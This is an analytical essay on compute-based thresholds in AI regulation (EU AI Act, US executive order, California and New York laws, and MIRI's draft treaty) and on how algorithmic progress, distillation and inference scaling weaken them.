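Several governments have AI laws that apply mainly to models that took more than a set amount of computing or money to train. Lawmakers who set such a threshold assume that a dangerous model will be expensive. This assumption is much more reliable for the newest models than for any particular ability, because an ability that needs a huge training run today may need a far smaller one in two years.

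### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold for general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

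The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. In April 2026 it was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The Secretary of Commerce had to update the thresholds regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

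California's bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the dollar figure would have risen only with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

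A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but has no training-cost threshold. All developers above the 10^26 threshold have some duties, and those with annual revenue over $500 million have more, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only the legislature can change these numbers, though a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. It covered models that met a combined threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from such a model with more than $5 million of computing, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version, signed in March 2026, dropped the dollar test and the distillation clause and adopted California's revenue test.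 The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can make rules under it. It is unclear whether that power extends to the 10^26 figure, which is part of the statute.

| Rule | Line | Status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | in force | European Commission |
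| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | revoked January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | vetoed September 2024 | a state agency, for the compute figure only |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | in force | state legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | same as SB 53 | in force from January 2027 | state legislature, possibly a new state office |

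### How a fixed line erodes

Suppose a dangerous ability needs a training run of 10^25 FLOP today, exactly at the EU's line. By the time-to-budget formula, a run of 10^24 FLOP will be enough after 2.1 years if better algorithms cut the required compute by a factor of 3 a year, the lowest of the main estimates, and after about seven months at the highest, 60. A further hundredfold drop, to 10^22 FLOP, would bring the ability within reach of a small laboratory:

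| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Models as capable as GPT-4 can already be trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model above that level, but 21 months later DeepSeek's V3 outperformed it using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. If regulators thought in 2023 that a model as capable as GPT-4 needed special attention, by the end of 2024 they could no longer have relied on the threshold alone to identify one.

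A dollar threshold weakens faster than a compute threshold because chips also get cheaper. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and the computing that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3, the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million would cost $10 million after 20 months, while the compute it needs would take 25 months to fall tenfold. SB 1047 would have covered only models above both a compute threshold and a dollar threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, and that number would have grown every year.

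A fixed compute threshold covers more models as budgets grow and computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators could have to supervise many models that are far from the frontier, while some models with abilities that once seemed alarming are below the threshold.

### Computing that the thresholds miss

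A threshold for training compute also does not count inference, the compute used to run the model. OpenAI's o3 solved more of the ARC puzzles when it made more attempts at each, with no additional training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains stop at some point, since a model needs suitable training to make use of 100,000 times more inference. But regulators cannot easily count inference in advance, because the total depends on how each customer uses the model. They could add a second, lower training threshold for some systems.

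Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP without those improvements.

Distillation creates a similar gap. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher but take less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A recital of the EU's Act, an explanatory passage before the articles, asks developers to count the computing they use to generate synthetic data. In practice this adds very little. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 takes about

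2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/30,000 of the threshold. The recital does not mention training the teacher, which took most of the compute. Fenwick adds that the Commission may still be able to bring such a student model under the rules, because the Act also lets it judge a model's capabilities by benchmarks and other technical tools.

New York's original clause was the most direct attempt to close this gap, but its $5 million minimum would have exempted cheap distillation such as the fine-tuning of s1. The clause would mainly have covered companies that trained their own large student models.

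### Hooker's criticism and the case for a filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations. She also argued that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could have derived the right number from theory.

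Hooker's main evidence was that small models were improving quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best models with at most 13 billion parameters went from an average score of 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Compute also doesn't measure how a developer trained its model to behave, so two models trained with the same amount of compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

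The biology threshold in Biden's order shows how hard it is to choose a number. Hooker reports that a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the threshold sixfold but did not appear more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

She recommended a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

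Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute usually means better predictions, better predictions usually mean more capability, and more capability often means more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They defend the threshold as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination. In their view, tests of what a model can do should then determine which safety measures it needs, and a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be able to drop the precautions.

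A training compute threshold can work like the first checks regulators use in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a full risk assessment only if it does. Such a check has to be cheap and early. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, when nobody can yet test the finished model, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold also usually gets a weaker model, at least with the methods available at the time.

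The commentary site Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to find methods that need less compute. That is true, but the effect is probably small, because developers already save money on every operation they avoid, and companies with few chips have to use them efficiently whatever the law requires.

Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less about the facts than about what a threshold is for. The largest training runs grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, so if regulators wanted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to keep pace with them, they would have to raise it to about 1.3 × 10^26 after two years. To keep covering models with a fixed dangerous ability, they would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24, even if algorithms improve by only a factor of 3 a year. No single number can serve both purposes, and Hooker's percentile would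 rise with the newest models and miss those that reach the dangerous ability with less compute.

Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that the models just above it are harmless as a reason to raise it. They read the EU's AI Act as aiming at the most advanced models at any given time, which would mean raising the threshold as the frontier advances.

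### What a threshold can still do

The record supports using a compute threshold to find the developers of the newest models. Nobody has stayed at the frontier on a small budget, so a government that wants early notice of new abilities can start with the companies that have the largest training runs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that light duties, such as registering a model with the government, impose little burden even when they apply to a harmless model. A threshold also exempts universities and small companies, although a fixed threshold will exempt fewer of them each year.

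Even for this purpose, a compute threshold has to be low enough to cover the best models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, was above the EU's threshold but below the one in California and New York.

Better algorithms weaken a compute test but not a revenue test. A revenue test also focuses the rules on companies with many customers and the means to comply. But a well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a leading model and face only the lighter duties. In California and New York, the revenue test also applies only to developers that have crossed 10^26 operations, so it does not cover a high-revenue company that trains efficiently enough to stay below that threshold. For example, Moonshot has enough revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that it nearly matched GPT-5 with a training run below even the EU's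 lower threshold.

A threshold on training compute cannot keep a given capability from criminals for long. The attackers in the British government's report of November 2026 used open models or resold access, so duties on a model's developer could help only if they applied before its release. A model trained with little compute can also be dangerous. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, and they doubt that compute thresholds suit such models.

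Each of these uses also depends on honest reporting of compute. Ansari found that the EU and US rules both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent way to check the figures or detect undeclared training runs. A company with a reputation and a large business in Europe has reasons to report honestly, but two rival governments that have agreed to stop training large models have much less reason to trust each other.

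### Proposals that need the barrier to last

Some proposals go much further than reporting and would ban large training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a ban. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out the text of a treaty led by the United States and China, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

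| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, to modify a model that existed before the treaty | banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft exempts smaller groups because they are slow. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24.

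Better algorithms would undo this arrangement. Suppose a dangerous model needs slightly more than 10^24 FLOP when the treaty starts. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, then after 2.1 years somebody could train an equivalent model in ten weeks on 16 unmonitored chips, and after 4.2 years they could do it in one week. If it falls by a factor of 60 a year, the one-week run, which nobody would have to report, would be possible after just over 13 months.

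Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient. They fear sudden jumps as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach might need far less computing than today's methods. Their proposal would limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

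The draft would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing how much compute models need to reach a fixed score, and letting an expert panel lower the cap as that amount falls. A lower cap would help with training in monitored data centres, but it would help with unmonitored chips only if inspectors could also find smaller and smaller groups of them.

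In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If a single home graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing would no longer work.

A ban would also have to come before anyone trained such a model. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. People bypassed the training cost of GPT-3 and of superhuman Go in the same way, by running copies of trained weights.

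### How much computing new ideas need

A cap on computing might itself slow algorithmic research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, such as better network designs and ways of dividing work among chips. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the experiments would have been possible under various caps.

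A very tight cap would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, whether it limited total operations to the level used to train GPT-2 or limited hardware to eight H100s. The experiments behind the original transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips from 2016. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware for a short time to check that they worked across many chips.

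So half of the innovations would have fit on hardware that Scher and colleagues propose to leave unmonitored. The same is true of other cases in the record. David Wu trained KataGo on V100 chips that were together slower than 16 H100s, and the AI agent that sped up nanochat's training needed only eight H100s. If AI systems can do such work on their own, interviewing human researchers will not be enough to enforce a ban.

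The study probably understates the computing involved. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and the methods that companies like OpenAI keep secret. But researchers under a cap would have used their chips more carefully, so they might have needed less computing than the papers report.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total number of operations also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and a looser cap might then slow research noticeably.

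An idea discovered on a small machine may still need a large one to be useful. Josephson estimates that most efficiency gains come from methods that work best at scale. If so, a ban on large training runs would make new ideas less valuable even if researchers kept finding them. Past rates of progress, which were achieved without a cap, may therefore overstate how quickly a ban would lose its effect, though no one has measured by how much.

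### Treating cost as a delay

A government can benefit from a cost barrier even if it is temporary. Heim and Pilz suggest using the period before a dangerous ability spreads widely to prepare for it. The leading developers would test their models for such abilities and warn the government. They and others would then use the strongest models to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

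Reporting thresholds fit this approach well because they only have to identify the companies likely to discover a new ability first. It does not matter if a cheap model could have the same ability two years later, as long as people have used those years to prepare.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview came close to testing the idea. Defenders had about five months before AI-assisted attacks began to rise, during which they disclosed record numbers of serious vulnerabilities. The attacks that followed mostly used known weaknesses, so it is unclear whether defenders still have a head start with Mythos's most advanced abilities.

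For some threats, a defence may take longer to develop than the delay allows, or may not exist. Heim and Pilz give biotechnology as an example of a field that may greatly favour attackers. In such cases they want governments to prepare early to slow the spread of the capability, including by limiting access to computing. Cutting an actor's computing to a tenth delays them by between seven months and 2.1 years, depending on how fast algorithms improve, but it doesn't delay someone who can download the finished model.

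### The objections

Enforcement is the most practical problem for any strict cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most ways of checking compliance still need years of research. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips sooner. But developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, which would let a cheating government spread a banned training run over small clusters.

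An agreement may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. If one secretly resumes, it can use all the chips it gained during the pause. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. This leaves the other side less time to respond, so both countries need more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the reasoning applies to any pause that lets chip production continue.

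Strict caps would also sacrifice benefits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would allow exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and they think even a 10% risk of extinction justifies the loss. Someone who considers that risk much smaller, or expects AI to bring large medical advances soon, would weigh that loss differently.

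The rules would apply well beyond the largest companies. At $3 per chip-hour, running 10^22 operations on H100s costs about $8,000 at full speed and about $20,000 at 40% of full speed. A university project of that size would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

That gives two governments a great deal of power over everyone else's research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports some controls on computing but warns that they could centralise control of an increasingly important technology. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave it in the hands of one to ten people. Their reply is strong only if superintelligence is likely to come soon and to obey its owners. Using cost as a delay raises a milder version of the problem, since a company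 or a government has to choose who gets the strongest model first and who stays exposed.

Nobody knows how long any of these delays would last. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20. The draft treaty's argument for research limits uses the lowest, a threefold gain each year, although MIRI has separately estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and recommends acting early. For now, he proposes tracking AI chips, equipping new ones to report their location, and requiring developers to disclose what their models can do, all of which are cheaper than a ban. Governments that never impose a cap could still use that information to judge how much time they have to prepare.
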